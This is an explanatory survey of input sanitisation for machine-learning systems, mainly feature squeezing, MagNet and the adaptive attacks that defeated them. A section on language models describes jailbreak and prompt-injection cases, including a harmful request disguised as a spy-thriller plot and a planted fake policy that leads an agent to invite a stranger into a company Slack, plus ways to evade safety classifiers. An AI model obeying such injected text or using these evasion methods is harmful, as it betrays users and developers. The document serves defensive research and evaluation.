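# Input sanitisation for machine-learning systems: feature squeezing, input transformation and safety classifiers compared

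## What input sanitisation is and what it defends against

Input sanitisation means changing, checking or blocking an input before a machine-learning model acts on it. The input might be a photograph sent to an image classifier or a prompt typed to a chatbot. Most inputs are harmless, but a few are designed to make the model fail, and the sanitiser has to neutralise or stop these without degrading the service for everyone else. Part of its appeal is that it doesn't change the model, so an operator can put a filter in front of a system that somebody else trained.

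*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by the stage at which they happen (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025). In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or the model's parameters before the model goes into service. Other attacks target a finished model through its inputs. Input sanitisation deals with those inputs at the time of use. Cleaning a training set is sometimes called "sanitisation" too, but it is a different subject with its own methods.

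### Three designs in one notation

Write f for the protected model and f(x) for its output on an input x.

An input transformation is a function g that alters every input, so that the system returns f(g(x)) instead of f(x). For example, g might blur an image slightly, recompress an image file or paraphrase a prompt. The assumption is that the attack depends on detail that g destroys and that the right answer does not. This design rejects no inputs, but legitimate inputs also lose detail, which can reduce accuracy on them.

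A consistency check runs the model f on both the original input x and a simplified version g(x), then compares the outputs. Slightly simplifying an ordinary photograph should barely change the prediction, so the system flags x if the two outputs differ by more than a set threshold. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) is the standard example.

The remaining design puts a classifier D in front of the model f. D labels each input x acceptable or unacceptable, and only inputs labelled acceptable reach f. Safety classifiers that screen chatbot prompts work this way.

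*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a survey of image defences, classes both consistency checks and classifiers as detectors because both end in rejecting an input. It separates them from preprocessing, which aims for a correct answer despite the attack. A study of a transformation therefore needs to measure only the model's accuracy on clean and attacked inputs, while a study of a detector must measure the share of attacks it catches and its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs it wrongly flags.

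### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case. An image network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but after a faint, calculated change to the pixels, it labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

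"Slightly" needs a definition, and the literature mostly uses three. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set them out for images whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square each pixel's change, add up the squares, take the root. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. The measures can disagree badly, as two alterations to a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all) show:

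| Distance | Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 784 | 1 |
| L2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 1 |

For each study, researchers choose one of these distances and set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, so the altered input x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A typical budget lets each pixel change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Sometimes a much smaller change is enough. Carlini and Wagner made one large image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

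Gradient-based attacks find such changes by holding a model's parameters fixed and adjusting the input to raise the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Training does the reverse, adjusting the parameters to lower the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by the full budget ε in that direction in one step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the result back inside the budget if necessary. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started this search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that the method does not depend on a lucky start. Carlini and Wagner's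 attack searches for the smallest change that works instead of fixing a budget in advance. It minimises the squared distance plus a penalty, ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), where ℓ is low once the model gives the attacker's label, and repeats this with different weights c.

None of the three distances matches human perception, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and a real attacker need not respect any of them. The case for using them is that they make claims testable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a model that resists small perturbations may still fail in real use, but one that cannot resist them almost certainly will. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of the field, describe even this "toy" problem of resisting small perturbations as largely unsolved.

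### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Language models introduced attacks that rely little on small perturbations. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish two of these by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer by trying to get an answer that the developer meant the model to refuse. One prompt in their experiments presented a request for dangerous technical instructions as part of the plot of a spy thriller. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by hiding instructions in data that the model reads. Another of their attacks planted a fake access policy where an AI agent would find it. The policy required the agent to invite a stranger to the company's Slack workspace before continuing its task.

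Vassilev and colleagues trace injections to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection attacks on databases. They call instructions hidden in data "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" for attempts by the user, while Nasr and colleagues call the hidden kind simply "prompt injection". The distinction affects which inputs a sanitiser needs to check. Jailbreaks arrive in the user's own messages, but injections can arrive in any web page, email or file that the system opens, so a filter on the chat box alone would miss them.

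### Why text has no agreed distance

When an attacker can change an image only slightly, it is fair to assume that the right answer stays the same. Text has no equivalent limit because, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, a reader can always tell two different strings apart. In their example from Shakespeare, changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" alters the meaning with a single word, while garbling the line with spellings such as "5umm3r's" changes many characters but preserves the meaning. They propose four constraints that an attacker might have to respect: keep the meaning, keep the grammar, keep most of the characters, and avoid arousing a reader's suspicion. Which of these matter depends on the setting. For example, a plagiarist needs good grammar, but people who download a pirated document do not mind signs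 of tampering.

The choice of rules for the attacker changes the results a good deal. Morris and colleagues asked people whether two well-known attacks, which swap words for supposed synonyms, had preserved the text's meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, the attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' pass mark of 4. When the researchers tightened one attack's rules to fit human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports the same weakness in four widely used substitution methods. This is partly because methods that take synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet ignore which sense of a word is meant. Much of the apparent fragility of text classifiers therefore came from loose rules for the attacker.

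Even a perfect measure of meaning would help little against jailbreaks. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog doesn't count as an attack on an image classifier, because the correct label changes too. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to. The developer wants to prevent certain outputs whatever the prompt, so the attacker can write anything, and Rando and colleagues conclude that no meaningful bound exists. They also point out that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, in reply to the argument that a ban without exceptions should be easier to enforce than correct behaviour in every context.

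Attack success is also harder to score. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Differences in judging alone can lead two studies to report very different attack success rates for the same defence.

### What the attacker knows

A static attacker targets the model without taking the defence into account, while an adaptive attacker knows of the defence and designs the attack against both. If the defence is a transformation g, the adaptive attacker attacks f(g(x)) as a single model. If it is a consistency check, the attacker looks for an x′ for which f(x′) and f(g(x′)) are the same wrong answer. If it is a classifier D, the attacker looks for an x′ that fools f and also passes D.

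A detector that works well against a static attacker can fail completely against one who knows how it works. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including a network that Gong and colleagues had trained to tell natural images of handwritten digits from adversarial ones. Against a static attacker, this network was right 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner then combined the digit classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which it output whenever the detector flagged an image. An ordinary targeted attack aimed at any of the other ten classes therefore had to fool both parts at once. It succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion than it needed against the undefended model.

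Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the system's internals. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the parameters and therefore the gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish those who receive the model's probability scores from those who receive only the final text. Grey-box access lies in between, but its definition varies. Aldahdooh and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has the training data but does not know the architecture, while the NIST taxonomy includes one who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

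An attacker's access to the model is separate from its ability to adapt to the defence, so a white-box test is not necessarily the harshest. The weakest attacker in Carlini and Wagner's detector study has full access to the model but does not know that a detector exists. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker no view of the internals, but lets it query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and refine the malicious web page after each reply.

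Security engineers use the term Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 text, for the rule that a defender should assume the design will become known. Carlini and colleagues apply it even to black-box settings and allow the defender only small secrets, comparable to a cryptographic key. Such a secret must be easy to replace after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Randomness generated afresh for each input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because anyone who knows roughly what the output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly states that a credible test must give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

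Real attackers are arguably often cruder than this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages whose adversaries cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Rando and colleagues grant that obscure and complicated defences have protected users, but such defences also keep outsiders from testing them properly. Resistance to static attacks is therefore worth having, but it is weak evidence of how a defence will perform once somebody studies it. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

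### The arithmetic of rare attacks

A detector has a further problem that needs no clever adversary. Suppose that 1,000,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are malicious. The detector catches 85% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 5%. It raises 85 true alarms. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 legitimate inputs, which makes 49,995 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is right is

85 / (85 + 49,995) ≈ 0.17%,

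or about one in 590. A better catch rate barely helps, since a detector that found all 100 attacks would only reach 0.2%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly one legitimate input in 12,000. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such systems.

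On a test set that is half malicious, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so precision figures from balanced benchmarks are a poor guide to precision on live traffic. If the system blocks automatically, it turns down 49,995 legitimate requests. If it passes alarms to staff instead, they will have too many to read with care. The 5% false-positive rate may also be optimistic. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that harmless prompts that look malicious raise the false-positive rates of jailbreak detectors, while adaptive attacks reduce their catch rates to nearly zero.

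Fifteen attacks got through. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of getting through, someone who tries ten times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often.

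## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions on an image and a simplified copy

An ordinary greyscale image allows 256 shades per pixel, far more than anyone needs to recognise a handwritten digit. An attacker can use the surplus shades to hide a perturbation. *Feature Squeezing*, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi of the University of Virginia released in 2017 and presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2018, describes a consistency check. The defender removes the surplus to make one or more simplified, or "squeezed", copies of each image, then checks whether the classifier changes its answer.

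Feature squeezing takes little computation and did very well in its first tests. Other researchers broke a version of it within months, and the argument that followed was largely about thresholds and perturbation budgets.

### Three ways to simplify an image

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to a smaller set of levels. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, the squeezer computes

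g(x) = round(x(2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1).

Squeezing to three bits rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart. A pixel at 0.60 becomes 4/7, or about 0.571. If an attacker changes it to 0.63, it still becomes 4/7. If the attacker changes it to 0.65, it becomes 5/7, or about 0.714, so rounding turns a change of 0.05 into one of 0.143. Squeezing therefore removes many small changes but enlarges a few. At one bit, only black and white remain, with the threshold at 0.5.

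Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. A 2×2 window has no single middle value, so Xu and colleagues take the larger of the middle two. If an attacker turns one pixel white in a dark area and the window holds 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, the result is 0.2 and the white dot disappears. Averaging would give 0.35 and leave a grey smudge.

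Non-local smoothing searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one it is cleaning, then replaces that patch with their average. Random noise differs from patch to patch and tends to cancel out, while an edge shared by all the patches remains. Xu and colleagues do not use this squeezer on handwritten digits because similar patches are hard to find in them.

### From two predictions to an alarm

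Here f(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, which add up to 1. The score for one squeezer g is the L1 distance between two such lists, the sum of the absolute differences:

score(x) = ‖f(x) − f(g(x))‖₁.

With three classes, a model might predict (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for the original image and (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) for the squeezed copy. The score is then 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.6. It ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when each prediction gives all its probability to a different class. Half the score is the share of probability that moved between classes, here 80%.

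When the system uses several squeezers, it keeps the largest score. An operator rarely knows which attack to expect, and Xu and colleagues assume that the squeezer suited to the attack will produce the largest score. The drawback is that one squeezer can cause a false alarm by itself if it distorts a legitimate image too much.

They set the threshold using only legitimate images, at a value that no more than 5% of them exceed. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, the threshold was 1.1402, so the score of 1.6 would raise an alarm. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 0.0029. This means that about 57% of the probability has to move before the CIFAR-10 detector reacts, compared with about 0.15% on MNIST. The thresholds differ because reducing a digit that is already nearly black and white to pure black and white barely affects the classifier, whereas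 blurring a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels can shift the prediction substantially even when nobody has attacked the image. The score measures how far the probabilities move, not whether the label changes, so a prediction that goes from 0.52 against 0.48 to 0.48 against 0.52 switches label but scores only 0.08.

Setting up the detector requires no adversarial examples and no training beyond fitting this threshold. Running it takes more computation, because the classifier has to process the original and every squeezed copy. This means three passes per image on MNIST and four on the colour datasets.

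### Results against static attackers

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For each dataset they took the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly and attacked them with full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the squeezing. The eleven attacks came from three untargeted methods and four targeted ones. They ran each targeted method twice, once aiming for the next class in the list and once for the class the model considered least likely. They dropped one method on MNIST because it produced unrecognisable images and another on ImageNet because their machine ran out of memory.

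| Dataset | Squeezers in the joint detector | Successful attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit depth, 2×2 median | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, 2×2 median, non-local | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, 2×2 median, non-local | 85.94% | 8.33% |

On ImageNet, the false-positive rate exceeded the 5% target for images that weren't used to set the threshold. The reported detection rates are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that did best against these same attacks.

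The detector also flagged 20% to 25% of the attacks that failed to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues consider this useful for an online service, because the service can detect an attacker from failed attempts before an attack succeeds. At the rates measured on MNIST, ten failed attempts would trigger two alarms on average, compared with 0.4 for ten legitimate images.

Each squeezer suits a different kind of perturbation. Bit-depth reduction works against the small changes that L-infinity and L2 attacks make to many pixels. A shift of 0.3 doesn't change a one-bit filter's output for any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, and on MNIST the filter restored the correct label for every image from the Carlini–Wagner L-infinity attack. It restored none from their L0 attack, which changes a few pixels so much that they cross the rounding threshold. The median filter works well against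 those isolated changes. On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 median filter raised the classifier's accuracy under the L0 attacks from zero to more than 75%.

These accuracy figures come from using the prediction on the squeezed image as the answer, which lowers accuracy on legitimate images. On MNIST, the one-bit filter lowered it only from 99.43% to 99.33%. On CIFAR-10, four-bit depth lowered it from 94.84% to 93.11%, and the 2×2 median filter lowered it to 89.29%. On ImageNet, the 2×2 filter lowered it from 69.70% to 65.40%, and a 3×3 filter lowered it to 62.10%. The joint detector avoids this loss because it returns the prediction on the original image, but it wrongly flags some legitimate images as adversarial.

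Xu and colleagues also advise against using a squeezer alone because an attacker who knows of a one-bit filter can submit an image whose pixels are each 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks uniformly grey to a person, but the filter turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. The comparison catches this because the classifier receives a grey square as the original and, for example, a clear figure 7 as the filtered copy.

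Squeezing can be combined with adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on adversarial examples. In a test on MNIST, a static attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.4, more than the 0.3 used in training. Accuracy was 14.84% with adversarial training alone, 87.60% with a one-bit filter on the ordinary model, and 94.21% with both defences.

### Standard attacks with more force

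The averages in the table don't show how much weaker the joint detector was against two older attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 21% of successful attacks by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack, and 55% of those by the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the step. On ImageNet it caught 43% and 64% respectively. It caught at least 91% of successful attacks by every version of the newer Carlini–Wagner method. Six of the eleven attacks were Carlini–Wagner variants, so a mix with fewer of them would have produced a lower average.

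Xu and colleagues suspect that the older attacks escape detection because they make larger perturbations, while squeezers work better against small ones. Their measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed images less than the Carlini–Wagner L-infinity attack did, in both L-infinity and L2 distance, yet the detector missed nearly half of the successful BIM images and almost none of the successful Carlini–Wagner ones. A likelier cause is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, which leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where slight simplification can push it back across. BIM keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, which can make the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

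Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They used the original classifiers and thresholds on 100 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and did not tailor their attacks to the detector at all. They simply raised κ, a setting in the Carlini–Wagner attack that fixes how far the wrong class's raw score must exceed every other. On CIFAR-10 the untargeted attack gave these results, where success means both fooling the classifier and escaping detection:

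| Required margin κ | Attack success rate | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

At a margin of 10, the value used in the original experiments, the targeted versions never succeeded, which agrees with the first paper. At 50 they succeeded at least 94% of the time. On MNIST the untargeted success rate rose from 0% at a margin of 10 to 87% at 40, though at 40 the largest change to any single pixel averaged 0.83. Sharma and Chen consider the distortion minimal in most of their images, but they concede that an iterated gradient attack clearly damaged the MNIST images. On CIFAR-10 the same attack succeeded every time while changing no pixel by more than about 0.07, roughly twice the usual limit of 8/255.

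Aldahdooh and colleagues found that attacks can evade feature squeezing even with the usual budget. They retested it on their own classifiers, with attackers who knew nothing of the detector and a false-positive rate of about 5%. Averaged over their white-box attacks, it detected 94.61% on MNIST, but only 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.07% on photographs of house numbers and 28.55% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, it detected 8.2% of projected gradient descent attacks with a budget of 8/255, and 0.2% when the budget was doubled. The averages depend on the mix of attacks, which included many versions of projected gradient descent. But that attack is common and easily available, so the first paper's 85% is not a safe estimate of the detection rate, even for an attacker unaware of feature squeezing.

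### MagNet: a squeezer that learns from data

Xu and colleagues wrote their squeezers by hand, but Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen trained one in *MagNet* (2017). Their system uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Since an autoencoder trains only on normal images, it should reproduce those well and adversarial ones badly. MagNet first rejects any image x whose reconstruction AE(x) has too large an error, ‖x − AE(x)‖. For colour images it also compares the classifier's predictions on x and AE(x), a check closely related to feature squeezing. It then classifies the reconstruction of each remaining image instead of the original. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that the rejection stage should handle large perturbations, and the reconstruction should handle small ones that the first stage misses.

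Xu and colleagues compared the detection stages of MagNet and feature squeezing by tightening their own thresholds until the false-positive rates matched. On MNIST, at a false-positive rate of 0.40%, MagNet caught 95.61% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.28%, feature squeezing caught 61.88% and MagNet caught 50.46%. Neither method is clearly better, but MagNet takes more work to set up because someone has to train the autoencoders. Lowering the false-positive rate also made feature squeezing miss more attacks. On MNIST, cutting false alarms to a tenth raised the share of missed attacks from one in fifty to about one in five, and a rate of 0.40% still means 4,000 false alarms per million legitimate images.

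In the retest by Aldahdooh and colleagues, MagNet's detection stage detected 78.69% of white-box attacks on MNIST, 10.11% on CIFAR-10 and 1.19% on Tiny-ImageNet, with false-positive rates below 1%. These figures exclude the reconstruction stage, which might have corrected some of the images the detector missed.

Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet was secure in a grey-box setting, though not against an attacker with full access. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier and knows that MagNet protects it, but doesn't know the parameters of the autoencoders. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks among them at random. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated MagNet in this setting. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that fooled the classifier through all of them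 while passing all of their detectors. To leave a safety margin, they set their own detectors to reject 1% of normal images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's. The resulting images transferred to the defender's autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, so hiding the parameters gave little protection against an attacker who could train good substitutes. The average L2 distortion was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an unprotected classifier.

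### Attacks designed around the squeezers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of both the classifier and the squeezing. They first tested single squeezers by looking for untargeted adversarial examples that still fool the classifier after squeezing.

Rounding hinders gradient-based attacks because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. He and colleagues ran the attack on the classifier without the rounding step, and after each iteration checked whether the rounded image would also fool the classifier. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. Gradients can pass through the median filter, so they attacked the filter and classifier together as one model.

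They succeeded on every image in every setting except two-bit depth on MNIST, where the rate was 99%. The cost in L2 distortion varied a good deal:

| Dataset | Defence | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 1-bit depth | 3.86 |
| MNIST | 3×3 median | 1.29 |
| MNIST | 1-bit depth and 2×2 median, joint detector | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit depth | 0.945 |
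| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median | 0.205 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit depth and 2×2 median, joint detector | 0.601 |

Median smoothing, the more useful squeezer against static attacks on colour images, gave no protection here. On MNIST, a larger 5×5 window helped the attacker, cutting the distortion needed to 0.612. Bit-depth reduction forced changes nearly three times as large on MNIST and more than four times as large on CIFAR-10.

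To beat the joint detector, He and colleagues ran two copies of the classifier, one on the original image and one on the smoothed version, and followed the gradients of both. They left the rounded copy out of the gradient but included it when computing the score, and accepted an image only if its score was below 0.3076. They again succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, their adversarial examples had a lower average score than the untouched originals (0.168 versus 0.225), meaning they were less suspicious by the detector's measure.

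The CIFAR-10 figures also show that the search was far from perfect. An image that beats the joint detector must produce nearly the same wrong prediction after rounding, so it will almost always beat the rounding squeezer alone. The smallest distortion needed to beat the three-bit squeezer should therefore be no more than about 0.601, but the attack on it averaged 0.945. These distortions are upper limits on what an attacker needs, and a better search would lower some of them.

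### The reply, and why the figures differ

Warren He and colleagues had attacked an early version of the detector. At about that time, Xu and colleagues described a simplified version in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), which reported detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against static attacks. In the early work, they had chosen the threshold that gave the best overall accuracy, which was 0.3076 on MNIST. In the conference version, they instead targeted a 5% false-positive rate, which gave a stricter threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier value.

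For that version, Xu and colleagues took the attack code, which He's team had shared with them, and ran it on their own MNIST classifier and the stricter threshold. The results changed markedly:

| Condition on MNIST | Untargeted | Target: next class | Target: least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off at 0.5, no limit on perturbation | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed cut-off, each pixel changes by at most 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
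| Random cut-off, no limit | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cut-off, attacker adapts to it, no limit | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

They attribute the fall from 100% to 68% to the different classifier and the stricter threshold, but they object mainly to the lack of any limit on the perturbation. An attacker who may change pixels freely can always turn one digit into another, and they found many of the successful images unrecognisable or suspicious. Hardly any attack succeeded when changes were capped at 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST.

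The 1% figure should be treated with caution because the attack by He and colleagues minimises L2 distance, and the largest pixel change in its successful images averaged 0.79. A cap on L-infinity therefore rules out most of what it produces, but an attack designed to work within the cap might do better. MNIST also suits this defence unusually well, because most of its pixels are close to pure black or pure white, and a change of 0.3 cannot push those across the cut-off at 0.5. The one-bit copy therefore stays almost the same whatever the attacker does within the cap. Colour photographs lack this property, and Xu and colleagues ran no adaptive attack on them because they had no version of the non-local filter that the attack code could use.

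As a countermeasure, they proposed drawing the cut-off at random from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5, so that the attacker cannot know exactly which pixels will turn white. This reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%. The rate rose again to 46.5%, with larger perturbations than before, when the attacker prepared for cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once. When the target was the least likely class, this prepared attack succeeded 28.5% of the time against the random detector, compared with 24% for the original attack against the fixed one. The random detector ought to be harder to fool, so this suggests that the first row of the table understates what an attacker can achieve.

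The two papers address different questions. He and colleagues show that an informed attacker can make the score small on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, at least with the looser threshold. Xu and colleagues show that a stricter threshold makes this harder on MNIST, and that one particular attack fails there if the changes to each pixel must stay small. They also note that the informed attack takes about 20 seconds per digit, some 60 times longer than the ordinary attack. That would deter few attackers who need only one image. The groups also disagree about how noticeable the changes are. He and colleagues describe a distortion of 4.76 on MNIST as very small, but it equals the effect of turning about 23 pixels from black to white.

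### Why combining weak detectors adds little

Feature squeezing combines several squeezers in the hope that one will catch an attack that evades another. On MNIST, evading the joint detector took only 23% more distortion than evading the one-bit depth squeezer alone, so He and colleagues asked whether other combinations do better.

One was an ensemble of MNIST classifiers, made up of a generalist that handles all ten digits and specialists that each handle a subset of digits that attacks tend to confuse. Disagreement among them should expose an adversarial image. To attack it, He and colleagues added up the losses of all the relevant classifiers and found, for each test image, an altered version that all of them assigned to the same wrong class. The distortion averaged 2.50, which was 81% more than was needed to fool a single classifier.

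He and colleagues also combined three independently designed detectors on CIFAR-10. The first was Gong and colleagues' trained network, and the second was a similar network by Metzen and colleagues that reads the classifier's internal activations. The third, by Feinman and colleagues, checks whether an image's activations in the last hidden layer fall in a region where normal images are common. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. To attack the system, He and colleagues combined the three into an additional "adversarial" class, as Carlini and Wagner had done with single detectors. The distortion needed rose from 0.11 with no defence to 0.18 with all three detectors, but they still describe it as imperceptible.

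Part of the reason is that attacks transfer between detectors. He and colleagues built examples against one detector at a time and tested them on the other two:

| Attack built against | Also fools Gong | Also fools Metzen | Also fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector adds almost nothing to Gong's and Metzen's, since nearly every image that fools either of them also fools it. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each catch about half of the images the other misses, which would be a real gain against a static attacker. But an adaptive attacker searches for images that fool all three detectors, and the small rise in distortion shows that such images lie close to the originals.

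### Later adaptive attacks

Both sides of the original exchange worked mainly with tiny images. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, studied a very similar check on ImageNet. Their check adds random noise to the image and measures the L1 change in the prediction, so it is the feature-squeezing score with noise as the squeezer. It separated adversarial from natural images perfectly when the attacker was unaware of it. They then added the expected score to the attack's loss, so that the attack would lower the score while also producing the wrong label. They also had the attack match the classifier's confidence in the original image instead of aiming for near certainty, because overconfident predictions change more under noise. On 1,000 images, the adversarial examples' scores began to overlap with those of natural images after about 100 steps, and then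 fell below them.

The same approach extends to real squeezers, because an attacker can compute gradients as if rounding changed nothing. Yu and colleagues name feature squeezing as a typical example of detectors that are easy to bypass this way. They report that earlier detectors caught none of the adaptive L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, even at a false-positive rate of 20%.

To become insensitive to noise, an adversarial image has to move deep into the region of the wrong class, whereas natural photographs lie only a few gradient steps from some other class. Their detector therefore also attacks each incoming image and rejects it if changing its label takes too many steps. In the worst case, the two checks together caught 49% of adaptive attacks, up from zero, while still rejecting 20% of legitimate images.

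An attacker also doesn't have to keep the changes to an image small. In *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021) used imitations of five Instagram filters, which alter the brightness, contrast and colour of the whole picture. An evolutionary algorithm chose a sequence of filters, and a second one inside it tuned their strength. The outer algorithm selected sequences that both fooled the classifier and kept feature squeezing's detection rate low. The attack doesn't need access to gradients, and it applies the same sequence to every image. With the thresholds from the original feature squeezing paper, feature squeezing detected under 5% of the filtered test images.

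These edited photographs look normal to anyone who uses social media, but they fall outside any L2 or L-infinity budget, so Xu and colleagues could fairly object that they never claimed to stop them. Squeezing a photograph by rounding colours or blurring neighbouring pixels does not undo added warmth or brightness, so the classifier makes the same mistake on both copies and the score stays low.

### Squeezing in 2025 and 2026

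Recent researchers mostly use feature squeezing as a baseline, often in a reduced form. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares a new detector against it, among other baselines, but uses only a 2×2 median filter and sets the threshold to allow 20% false positives. The original joint detector also uses bit-depth reduction and, for colour images, non-local smoothing, and it aims for 5% false positives. Outperforming the reduced version therefore doesn't show that a detector would outperform the full method.

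Three other papers use squeezing only to transform the input, without comparing predictions, a standalone use that Xu and colleagues advised against. *Medusa* (2025), which presents an attack on medical systems that retrieve images and text, tests it against four defences, including a reduction in bit depth from eight bits to four. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares an eye-inspired filter with a reduction to three bits. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) tests depths of three to seven bits and two sizes of median filter on classifiers that include small models for portable devices, using 500 images and FGSM attacks that don't account for the defence.

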